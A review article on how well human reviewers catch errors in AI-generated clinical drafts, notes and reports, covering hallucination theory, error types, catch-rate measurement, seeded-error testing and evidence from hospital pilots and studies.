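# How well human review catches errors in generative AI output

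## Generated drafts, their errors and the people who check them

Generative AI systems produce new text, images or computer code on request. Where the result matters, as in medicine, law and finance, organizations commonly have a reviewer, a person who checks the output before anyone relies on it and can change or reject it. Hospitals that use AI to draft replies to patients' messages are a well-documented example.

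### One reply, from prompt to sending

In March 2024, doctors at the University Medical Center Groningen, in the Netherlands, began receiving such drafts in their Epic electronic health record. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed sixteen weeks of use in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. When a message arrives through the patient portal, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo sorts it into one of four categories (general questions, test results, medications or paperwork), each with its own prompt. The software adds the patient's message and selected facts from the chart, such as age, allergies, current medicines and coming appointments, and a larger model, GPT-4, writes a draft. The doctor sees the message and draft together and chooses to start from the draft or from a blank page. The software prevents the draft from being sent immediately, and the hospital requires doctors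 to review it.

The prompts used at Groningen are secret under its agreement with Epic, but *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes several candidate prompts from a similar project at the University of Wisconsin. These tell the model to act as a helpful, respectful and honest primary care provider, to avoid mentioning other physicians, and to write a reply that has a formal greeting and uses details from the record. Wisconsin's packet also included the most recent clinical note.

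In one Groningen exchange, a patient who had recently had norovirus was due to send in a stool sample. The draft explained that the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and advised waiting that long. The doctor's reply advised waiting four weeks, named the test (calprotectin, a marker of gut inflammation), explained what would follow if the value came back high, and wished the patient well. The draft was not plainly false, but it lacked a clinical plan.

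Patients are told different things about the use of AI to draft replies. Wisconsin tells them that AI may help draft replies but does not label individual messages. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a draft about elbow pain that ends with a notice that a named employee had reviewed and edited the message. The notice was part of the draft, so it was already there before anyone had reviewed the message.

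Doctors in these early projects discarded much of what the software wrote. In Groningen, they started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but only about a quarter of all replies kept a tenth or more of the draft's wording. Wisconsin's doctors used 17.5% of 7,605 drafts. At a New York health system, staff used 19.4% of drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), and the software drafted replies even to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit a draft before sending it.

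Newer drafts appear to need less editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six Mayo Clinic clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages that called for clinical judgment. They judged that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with roughly 70% of those from two systems that the hospital managed itself. These ratings reflect only the problems that clinicians noticed, so a draft rated as needing no editing could still contain an error. The Groningen figures have a similar gap. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues take the adoption rate as a sign of safe use, but they measured word overlap and time, and did not count errors in the drafts or the replies sent.

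### Why false passages read like true ones

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text. It assigns a probability to every token (usually a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Groningen set it to 0 so that the same input would give the same draft, while Epic had fixed Wisconsin's at 1. A low temperature makes drafts repeatable but not necessarily accurate, because the model also repeats its errors when given the same input.

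Under this procedure, a model gets grammar right more reliably than facts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains the difference with photographs of pets. Given enough labeled pictures, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs because they differ in regular ways. If the same pictures are labeled with each pet's birthday, no program can learn to predict the birthdays, because nothing in the pictures corresponds to them. Spelling and sentence structure also follow regular patterns, so a model with enough training text almost always gets them right. A date or citation that appears only once in the training text is like a pet's birthday, but the model still produces something in the right form, in the same confident prose.

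Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this into mathematics. They imagine a sorting task: given a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors, decide which is which. Any language model can do the sorting, since one can label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. They then prove, for a model fresh from its first stage of training, that

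(rate of errors in generated text) ≳ 2 × (rate of mistakes in the sorting task),

apart from correction terms that are small when the model fits its training text well and a question has many possible wrong answers. Where no pattern exists, sorting is a coin flip, wrong half the time, and the bound on generated errors approaches 100%. For isolated facts the result takes a simpler form. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement in that text is true. Their earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), adds that the trouble does not come from producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do. It comes from fitting a model to the overall distribution of language.

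Later training stages reduce such errors, but the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a model that always answers scores higher. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model answered nearly every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and so ranks below o4-mini on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. None gave the Production Guild of Great Britain or admitted not knowing, and one answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", a phrase that would not in itself alert a reader who did not already know the answer.

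Researchers disagree about whether hallucinations can be eliminated. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, describes a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can decline to answer. Much of the dispute is over the definition of a hallucination. The proof defines it as any departure from the one correct output, which would include "I don't know", whereas OpenAI counts only false answers.

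### Errors of commission, errors of omission and harm

Four terms describe what can be wrong with a generated text.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Generated content that is false, or that the source it should rest on does not support | An article reports that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine; the summary states that the regulator rejected it |
| Error of commission | Something wrong that is present in the output | A draft reply quotes another patient's test result |
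| Error of omission | Something that should be in the output and is missing | A draft reply about worsening pain leaves out when to seek urgent care |
| Harmful output | Output that could injure or wrong someone if used as it stands | A draft reply to a parent reveals what a teenager told the doctor in confidence |

Cossio's vaccine example is a hallucination that contradicts the material supplied to the model. Other hallucinations, such as the invented meanings of PGGB, contradict only facts outside that material. A reviewer can catch the vaccine error by comparing the summary with the article, but has to consult other sources to check the acronym. Every hallucination is an error of commission, but errors of commission also include bad advice based on correct facts.

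Omissions are sometimes classed as hallucinations, and Cossio's taxonomy allows for this. Separating them is more useful for understanding review, because errors of commission appear in the text, where a reviewer can question them, but noticing an omission requires some idea of what a complete answer would contain. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) sorted the faults in Stanford's drafts into 59 types. The errors of commission include a wrong name in the greeting and data from another patient's chart. The omissions include a failure to escalate a worrying case and missing instructions on what to do if things get worse. Drafts also commonly leave out questions. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with clinicians' own replies and found that the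 models had particular trouble asking patients for further information, such as whether a pain is only in the lower back.

Two benchmarks suggest that omissions make up a large share of the medical danger. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) had 29 physicians judge possible medical actions in 100 consultation cases, and included "do nothing" as a comparison so that harm from inaction would count. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which summarizes the results for 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. *IatroBench* (2026) scored harm from omission and commission separately for six models. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while average commission harm never exceeded 0.61. These scores deserve more caution because a version of Claude Opus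 did the scoring and Opus was also among the models tested. Neither benchmark measured drafts that a doctor had already corrected.

The other categories also don't determine whether a draft does harm. A misspelled greeting hurts nobody, but a true statement can do damage if it reaches the wrong person. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of teenagers' and parents' messages in which the AI twice disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for. In another study in the review, which used 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts were judged to risk severe harm or death, though this was an older model in an artificial setting.

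These definitions do not settle every case, so any count of errors depends partly on who does the counting. The six clinicians in the Mayo Clinic comparison agreed only weakly about how correct a draft was. Their weighted kappa was 0.25 for correctness and 0.58 for completeness, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

### Who checks a draft, and who checks the system

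The Groningen doctor who receives a draft also signs the reply, but in other settings two people share that work. For example, a trainee lawyer might ask a chatbot for a draft brief and read it through before a partner reads it and signs the filing. The trainee, as the user, knows what was requested and which documents the chatbot was given. The partner, as the professional who signs, is responsible for the text but may see only the finished pages. In some fields, the person who signs also has a legal duty to check the text. Both the trainee and the partner are reviewers of a single output.

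Second-line staff, who work in risk management or compliance, assess the system rather than read each brief. They consider whether it is fit for its purpose, how often and in what ways it fails, and whether the organization's controls are adequate. An AI committee, a standing group drawn from several functions such as law, information security and the business units, approves or refuses the use of the system and may continue to oversee it. Both groups usually rely on test results and other people's reports.

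The term "second line" comes from the three lines of defense, a scheme common in banks and other large organizations. The first line is the business units that use a system and are responsible for its risks, and it includes both the trainee and the partner. The second line is the risk and compliance functions that check those units. The third line is internal audit, which independently examines the work of the first two.

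Judging a system reveals different faults from judging its individual outputs, as the preparations in Groningen show. To judge the system, the team that wrote the prompts tried each version on at least twenty past messages per category, and clinicians from the hospital's AI team commented on correctness, harmfulness and usefulness. Six other physicians then tested the final version for three months in a dummy copy of the record system. But a fault that occurs in one draft in a hundred has only about an 18% chance of appearing in a batch of twenty, so some rare faults will probably be left for the doctors to find. The doctors sent about nine replies each during the study and had no access to the prompts. One of them might well notice a wrong dose, but could not have worked out from nine messages whether the system regularly got doses wrong.

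Much therefore depends on how well each group does its part. How often do reviewers identify faulty output (their catch rate), and how can anyone measure this when some errors escape, meaning they remain in the text after review? Are some kinds of error, harm or bias easier to catch than others? Why do competent people approve faulty text, and how much of this is due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself? What resources does careful checking take, which aids for reviewers have worked when tested, and what does the law require of the person who signs? Among those who judge systems, why do risk and compliance staff without technical training find generative AI hard to assess? Do the training programs and committees that organizations have set up in response help?

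## How to measure whether review works

A reviewer can approve a faulty draft or reject a correct one, so measuring review takes at least two rates. The catch rate, d, is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer marks as faulty. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer marks as faulty. The results also depend on the error prevalence, p, which is the share of drafts that are faulty before review. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, measures appropriate reliance by a similar pair of rates, how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. According to Williams, no body of evidence on appropriate reliance exists for legal AI.

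### From catch rate to escaped errors

A randomly chosen draft is faulty with probability p, and the reviewer misses the fault with probability 1 − d. The expected number of escaped errors is therefore

escaped errors per draft = p(1 − d).

This treats each faulty draft as containing one error and assumes that the reviewer fixes everything they catch. The reviewer rightly flags a draft with probability pd and wrongly flags one with probability (1 − p)f, which gives

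share of flags that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 drafts, with p = 5%, d = 30% and f = 4%.

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 15 caught | 35 escaped | 50 |
| Correct drafts | 38 false alarms | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 53 | 947 | 1,000 |

Only 15 of the 53 flags (about 28%) are correct. Review has lowered the share of faulty drafts from 5% of all drafts to 3.7% of approved ones. If a better AI system lowered p to 1% and the reviewer's two rates stayed the same, the reviewer would miss 7 errors, but only 3 of about 43 flags would be correct.

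A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, since anyone can catch every error by flagging every draft. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI models as checkers of clinical notes and found that one simple rule flagged 98.7% of the notes with no planted error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human oversight. The theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell faulty output from correct output and how readily they raise an alarm. Telling reviewers to be stricter may only make them flag more drafts, without making them better at telling faulty drafts from correct ones.

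Adding another reviewer helps less than it might seem. If a second person with the same 30% catch rate reads all 1,000 drafts, and the two miss errors independently, 50 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 24.5 errors escape. If both miss the same errors, 35 still escape. The actual number is probably in between, even when the reviewers never confer, because some errors are hard for everyone. If each reviewer catches half of the 25 easier errors and a tenth of the 25 harder ones, the average catch rate is still 30%, but 26.5 errors escape both readings. A second reviewer also adds false alarms. If a flag from either reviewer counts and their false alarms are independent, the number rises from 38 to about 74.

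### What approvals, edits and confidence leave out

Organizations often have records of how many drafts their reviewers approve. In its guidance *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, asks for a log of when reviewers override an AI decision and why. Such a log is useful for learning what reviewers object to, but the catch rate can't be calculated from the number of objections. The share of drafts flagged is pd + (1 − p)f, one known figure that depends on three unknown ones. The reviewer in the example approves 94.7% of drafts. A much better reviewer, who catches 45 of the 50 errors and raises 8 false alarms, has the same approval rate, as does someone who flags 53 drafts at random and catches about 3 errors.

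As with the Groningen and Mayo Clinic drafts, edit rates cannot reveal errors that nobody noticed. A reviewer can rewrite the greeting and leave the wrong dose. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot of an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The pilot used the vendor's figure for how much of the text physicians edited and physicians' own ratings of errors in 356 of 7,545 notes. Neither measure can reveal errors that the physicians didn't notice.

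An experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) shows how much the number of drafts reviewers edit can differ from the number of errors they catch. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians a set of drafts, four of which contained known errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, which corresponds to 7 to 9 of the 20 physicians. But 13 to 15 physicians failed to address the error adequately, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft without properly fixing the error. 75% of the participants considered the drafts safe.

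Reviewers' confidence is not a reliable sign that review has worked, either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a stated requirement but passed the automated checks supplied with the task. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants did not fix 43 of these defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

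Time spent seemed more informative in this study. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Some of that difference may be time spent repairing the defect after finding it.

Another approach is to count the errors found after review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in AI-generated research and development work, recording what kind of human review each output had and how long each defect took to find. This method counts real errors in real work, but it misses those nobody discovers, so it gives only a minimum for the number that escaped review.

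### Testing with seeded errors

A seeded error avoids this problem because the tester knows it is there. The tester plants errors in some drafts, mixes them with drafts believed to be correct, and has reviewers check them all as they normally would. The share of planted errors that reviewers identify estimates d, and the share of correct drafts that they flag estimates f. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which each physician handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts. The drafts included four errors, and the researchers checked the physicians' edits to see whether these were gone before the reply was "sent".

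A useful estimate takes more errors than one might expect. If reviewers face n seeded errors and each is an independent trial, the 95% margin of error on the catch rate is about

1.96 × √(d(1 − d)/n).

Estimating a catch rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 seeded errors (n = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81). With only 20, the margin is about 20 points, too wide to distinguish a reviewer who catches a sixth of errors from one who catches nearly half. Narrowing the margin to 5 points takes more than 320. Without seeding, to collect 80 natural errors, an organization whose drafts are faulty 5% of the time would have to check about 1,600 drafts thoroughly enough to know whether each was faulty.

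Twenty physicians who each face the same four errors also make 80 decisions, but these are not 80 independent trials. A different four errors might have been much easier or harder to catch. In the programming study, the share of silent defects that participants resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A tester could therefore make the same reviewers look careless or excellent by choosing which errors to plant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework for human oversight in which error detection similarly depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability.

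The main objection to seeding is that planted errors may differ from the ones the AI system makes. The objection is serious, partly because realistic errors are hard to construct. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from clinical notes, only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally, and an awkward gap could itself alert a reviewer.

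The same study illustrates how badly results can transfer to real notes, though its checkers were AI models rather than people. One checker flagged 36.9% of notes with a seeded omission, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. With the same settings, it flagged 85.1% of commercial scribes' notes with a verified omission, but also 44.2% of those in which an earlier search had found no error. Each seeded note lacked exactly one fact, while real notes tended to be less complete throughout. After recalibration, this checker still did better than a simpler one, as it had on the seeded notes. Seeded tests may therefore be more reliable for comparing two ways of reviewing than for predicting the catch rate in daily work.

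The test can also change how people review. In the programming study, four of every six tasks contained a defect, a much higher rate than most reviewers would meet in their daily work. Participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain part of the rise, but participants may also have looked harder after learning that they had missed defects.

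Some of these problems have partial remedies. Testers can plant errors that the system made in the past, although these will lean toward noticeable errors, since somebody must have noticed them. They can keep planted errors rare and mix them into ordinary work without announcing which drafts contain them, provided that someone removes any that reviewers miss before the draft reaches a patient or a court. The ICO's guidance lists a similar option, "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to check that human input is meaningful. All this takes more effort than confirming that a review procedure exists. Langer, Lazar and Baum, in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see the choice between simple checklists that may not work and resource-intensive testing as a central difficulty in enforcing oversight rules.

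### Uncertain answer keys

Calculating any of the rates so far requires knowing which drafts contain errors. A tester who seeds a draft with an error knows about that one, but the draft may also contain errors that the tester never noticed. If a reviewer flags one of those, the tester will wrongly record a false alarm unless someone checks the flag.

The number of errors in real output can be highly uncertain. Bergman and colleagues (2026), working for a scribe vendor, compared AI-written and clinician-written notes from 385 consultations in five countries. Fox and colleagues report that clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Bergman and colleagues published both figures. At those rates, 1,000 notes would include 62 faulty ones by the clinicians' count and 244 by the automated reviewer's. A reviewer who correctly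 flagged 50 notes that both counts include would have a catch rate of 81% by the first count and 20% by the second.

Much of such a gap can come from the checker's standard. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote from 142 consultations. An AI model proposed possible errors, and a panel of AI models that included the same model decided which to uphold. One of the judging models upheld 9.3% of a sample of possible errors when told to reject any it could defensibly refute, and 79.0% when given a lenient instruction and the same evidence. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained at least one confirmed error.

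A physician's judgments only partly supported the strict count. The physician, who was on the research team but did not know the panel's verdicts, agreed with 20 of 21 errors that the panel had upheld, but also judged all nine rejected findings in the same batch to be real failures. Those nine came from findings that the panel had rated as important, so they are not typical of everything it rejected. Even so, they suggest that a strict answer key leaves out errors that a clinician would want to know about, and flagging one of them would count as a false alarm.

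Using experts' own documents as the answer key doesn't solve the problem either. Fox and colleagues' omission study used AI models to compare 98 clinician-written reference notes, from two collections, with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged about 7 and 11 per note. A written standard does seem to help. Without one, two AI models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more than would be expected by chance (a kappa of 0.18). Kappa was 0.66 when models used a written rubric, but the pair of models and the set of details had also changed.

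### Two tests of success

A catch rate alone doesn't show whether review is worth having. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), calls oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, but doesn't specify what to compare those outcomes with. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, offer two possible tests. One is whether the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, which suits an organization that might otherwise use the output unchecked. The other is whether they do at least as well as the person working unaided, which suits an organization that might otherwise do without AI. In their experiment, physicians worked with a non-generative AI that classified heart sounds, and they failed the first test when the AI was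 reliable and the second when it was not.

The first test gets harder to pass as AI improves. In the worked example, the reviewer catches 15 errors and raises 38 false alarms. If they fix all 15 errors, and every error matters equally, review beats the AI alone as long as they spoil fewer than 15 of the 38 correct drafts they wrongly flagged. With p at 1%, the reviewer fixes only 3 errors but still raises about 40 false alarms, so spoiling 3 correct drafts would cancel the benefit.

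*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most involved AI that classified items or made recommendations, and about 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Comparing the combination with the better of the two is stricter than Schlicker and colleagues' first test, because the combination has to beat the human as well as the AI.

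The average combines two opposite results. The pair did better than either partner alone when the human was the stronger one (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one experiment included in the analysis, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone, the AI scored 73% and the two together scored 69%. With the same set-up for identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

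The overall loss may not be a fixed fact about people and machines. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022–23. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that only 10 had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers during the task. Human–AI pairs tended to do better with such feedback, but the evidence was tentative and no study had varied feedback experimentally. This criticism may matter less for review at work, where reviewers may never learn which errors they missed.

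*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer synthesis specific to generative AI, used AI agents to find and code 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier analysis. It found the same pattern. Humans working with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The human checks on the agents' work were also small. Individual studies can differ from these averages. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, an older model, outperformed GPT-4o alone. These experiments cover many ways of working with AI, including writing with it and dividing up a task, so their averages are only indirect evidence about a person checking a finished draft.

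## Which factual errors reviewers catch and which they miss

Biro and colleagues' test of physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages is closer to everyday review than most of those experiments. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors planted in the drafts. Between 5 and 7 physicians corrected each error, and the average physician missed nearly three of the four.

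Fox and colleagues, who summarize the same experiment, report that the physicians caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is surprising because omissions would seem harder to notice. But the result is based on very few errors. With 20 readers, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is about 11% to 47% for an error that 5 caught and about 18% to 57% for one that 7 caught. A sample this small could fail to show a fairly large difference between the two kinds of error.

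Other studies have measured catch rates from 20% to more than 90%. Some of this spread comes from differences in reviewers' experience and in what each study counts as a catch. The kind of error also matters, especially whether it contradicts something the reviewer already knows or can see.

### Invented and altered facts

An invented procedure in an emergency department note was fairly easy to catch. Song, Park and colleagues tested a small language model that drafts discharge notes at a hospital in Seoul (*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, 2025). Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand and then, after an hour's break, edited the model's drafts for the same cases. The researchers audited the drafts and found one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians deleted it,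 and the least experienced one left it in.

Five out of six is a much higher rate than the one for patient messages, but it comes from a single error. Even if that error were typical, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 97%. The conditions were also favorable, because each physician had recently written up the same patient and the splint contradicted something they had read. Doctors who check notes about their own patients have a similar advantage, but a law partner who sees only a trainee's finished brief may not.

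Some AI scribe errors should be just as obvious to the clinician who held the consultation. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and found that two had described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. However, they compared the notes with transcripts and did not test whether a clinician would have removed these descriptions before signing.

Invented statements that sound like routine advice seem harder to catch. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians, all co-authors, review AI-written summaries of consultations and hospital stays with the source text in front of them. In the 38 of 75 reviews done without automated help, the clinicians removed or rewrote only 47% of the sentences that the source did not support.

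A summary from one of the collections used in the study shows what such sentences can look like. It includes an instruction for the patient, a 58-year-old man with heart failure, to monitor his blood pressure and report any changes. It also includes a statement that a nurse will review his medications and explain how to take them. In the conversation, the doctor gave no such instruction about blood pressure and said only that the nurse would come in and see him soon. Both sentences would be ordinary in a real note, so a reader has no reason to doubt them without going back to the conversation.

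Even 47% may overstate how many of these errors the clinicians recognized. A reviewer can remove a false claim by accident while rewriting a sentence for style, and one of the three clinicians said they rewrote most summaries from scratch.

Experts do not always agree on whether a small change of meaning is an error. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, to rewrite 63 psychiatric notes in language that patients could follow. In one note, the model changed "No suicidality" to a statement that the patient did not express any suicidal thoughts. To a psychiatrist, the original also rules out suicidal intentions and behavior. Another note described a patient who felt that she slept but did not look at the clock, and the new version described her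 as feeling that she did not sleep.

Three psychiatrists compared the notes and sorted the errors into five types, including actions attributed to the wrong family member and abbreviations expanded into the wrong term. On a subset of the notes, their agreement was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where, as with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67. The psychiatrists had both versions side by side and were looking for errors, so a busy reviewer who reads only the new version would probably miss many of the changes they found.

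Reviewers may also notice an error and decide that it does not matter. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read radiology reports with injected errors, without knowing how many errors each report contained. They logged an average of 1.3 errors per reading when a report had one or two injected errors, 2.7 when it had three or four, and 4.2 when it had five to seven. In 32 readings of reports with no injected errors, they logged three in total. These counts may include problems that nobody planted, so they are not catch rates, but they suggest that radiologists who have to list every error find a good share of them and raise few false alarms.

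The researchers intended every injected error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the hallucinations they logged to be insignificant. An extra finding in a report is often benign. In ordinary work, a doctor might notice one and leave it in, and a study that counts only corrections would record this as a miss.

Without a source text, reviewers have to rely on what they know. The MEDEC benchmark tests this with clinical texts that are either correct or contain one wrong statement. According to Fox and colleagues, two physicians judged 81% and 69% of the texts correctly. These percentages include correct texts that the physicians rightly passed, so the share of errors they caught could be higher or lower. Medical knowledge helps reviewers catch a treatment that makes no sense for the diagnosis, but it is much less useful for catching a plausible dose that isn't the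 patient's actual dose.

### Errors in text that people wrote or dictated

Some of the highest catch rates come from experiments in which researchers planted errors in ordinary radiology reports, so they measure proofreading rather than the review of AI output. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes one such test with 200 reports, in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors and less senior radiologists caught 80.0%.

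*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve radiologists on 100 Chinese emergency reports, half of which contained errors, 64 in total. In the main comparison, residents found 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors, while more experienced radiologists found between 68.8% and 93.8%. The paper also cites a study of head CT reports in which human readers found 33% to 69% of factual errors.

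Many of these errors contradict something else in the same report. For example, a report might place a bone fragment beside the left little finger in one section and the right one in the conclusion, or give the size of a liver lesion as 1.2 cm and later as 1.2 mm. An attentive reader can catch either mistake without seeing the scan. An AI summary that gives the same wrong dose throughout has no such contradiction. The radiologists also saw far more errors than they would in normal work, so the higher figures here probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in everyday AI drafts.

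The most striking evidence that checking can work comes from notes dictated using speech recognition. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith et al., 2026) reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these percentages are shares of notes with at least one such error, review removed all such errors from about seven of every eight affected notes.

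The figures appear to come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), a study of notes that professional transcriptionists also worked on. Transcriptionists correct dictated text for a living, unlike a doctor who glances over a draft between patients. The fall from 63.6% to 7.8% is therefore better evidence for dedicated checking than for a quick review by the clinician who signs the note.

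Speech recognition also makes somewhat different errors from a scribe based on a language model. In a test of dictation software that O'Kane and colleagues describe, an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day came out as at least ten minutes, which an orthodontist would probably notice. Dictation software is meant to reproduce what somebody said, but the scribe also has to select what belongs in the note, so it can leave out something important without writing anything false.

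### How common omissions are

Omissions are often the most common fault in AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI scribes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of errors. In their own audit, 31.3% of notes had at least one verified failure, and the most common type was missing or wrong allergy and medication information.

Published error rates can look contradictory because some count sentences and others count documents. O´Kane and colleagues give rates of 1.47% of note sentences for hallucinations and 3.45% of transcript sentences for omissions. Bedi and colleagues cite a study of emergency department summaries in which 42% contained at least one hallucination. These figures are closer than they seem. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of being a hallucination, the chance that a 30-sentence note contains at least one is

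1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%.

The omissions were less often serious than the hallucinations. According to O´Kane and colleagues, 16.7% of omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, compared with 44% of hallucinations. Multiplying these shares by the sentence rates gives major hallucinations in about 0.65% of note sentences and major omissions in about 0.58% of transcript sentences. A transcript is usually longer than the note, so there may still be more major omissions than major hallucinations per consultation, but the difference would be much smaller than in the raw counts. In the NOHARM benchmark, by contrast, omissions accounted for most of the severe errors. NOHARM tested medical advice, and leaving out an urgent referral is likely to do more harm than leaving out a detail of a conversation.

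### Are omissions harder to catch?

Omissions ought to be harder to catch because, as O'Kane and colleagues point out, a reviewer has to recognize what is absent. The summary for the tennis player lists his cataract removal three months earlier and seems complete on that subject, but it leaves out that the doctor also confirmed the patient had no vision problems. To notice the gap, a reviewer would probably need to remember the conversation or reread the transcript.

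If so, reviewers should find a smaller share of omissions than of false statements. Three studies each allow this comparison within a single group of reviewers.

| Text and reviewers | False or altered statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted patient messages, 20 physicians (Biro and colleagues) | About a quarter to a third corrected | About a quarter to a third corrected |
| AI-written summaries, three clinicians with the source text (Bedi and colleagues) | 47% removed or rewritten | 50.4% highlighted |
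| Ordinary radiology reports, residents (Shen and colleagues) | 33% and 33% of miscellaneous errors, such as wrong dates or units | 25% and 50% of critical omissions |

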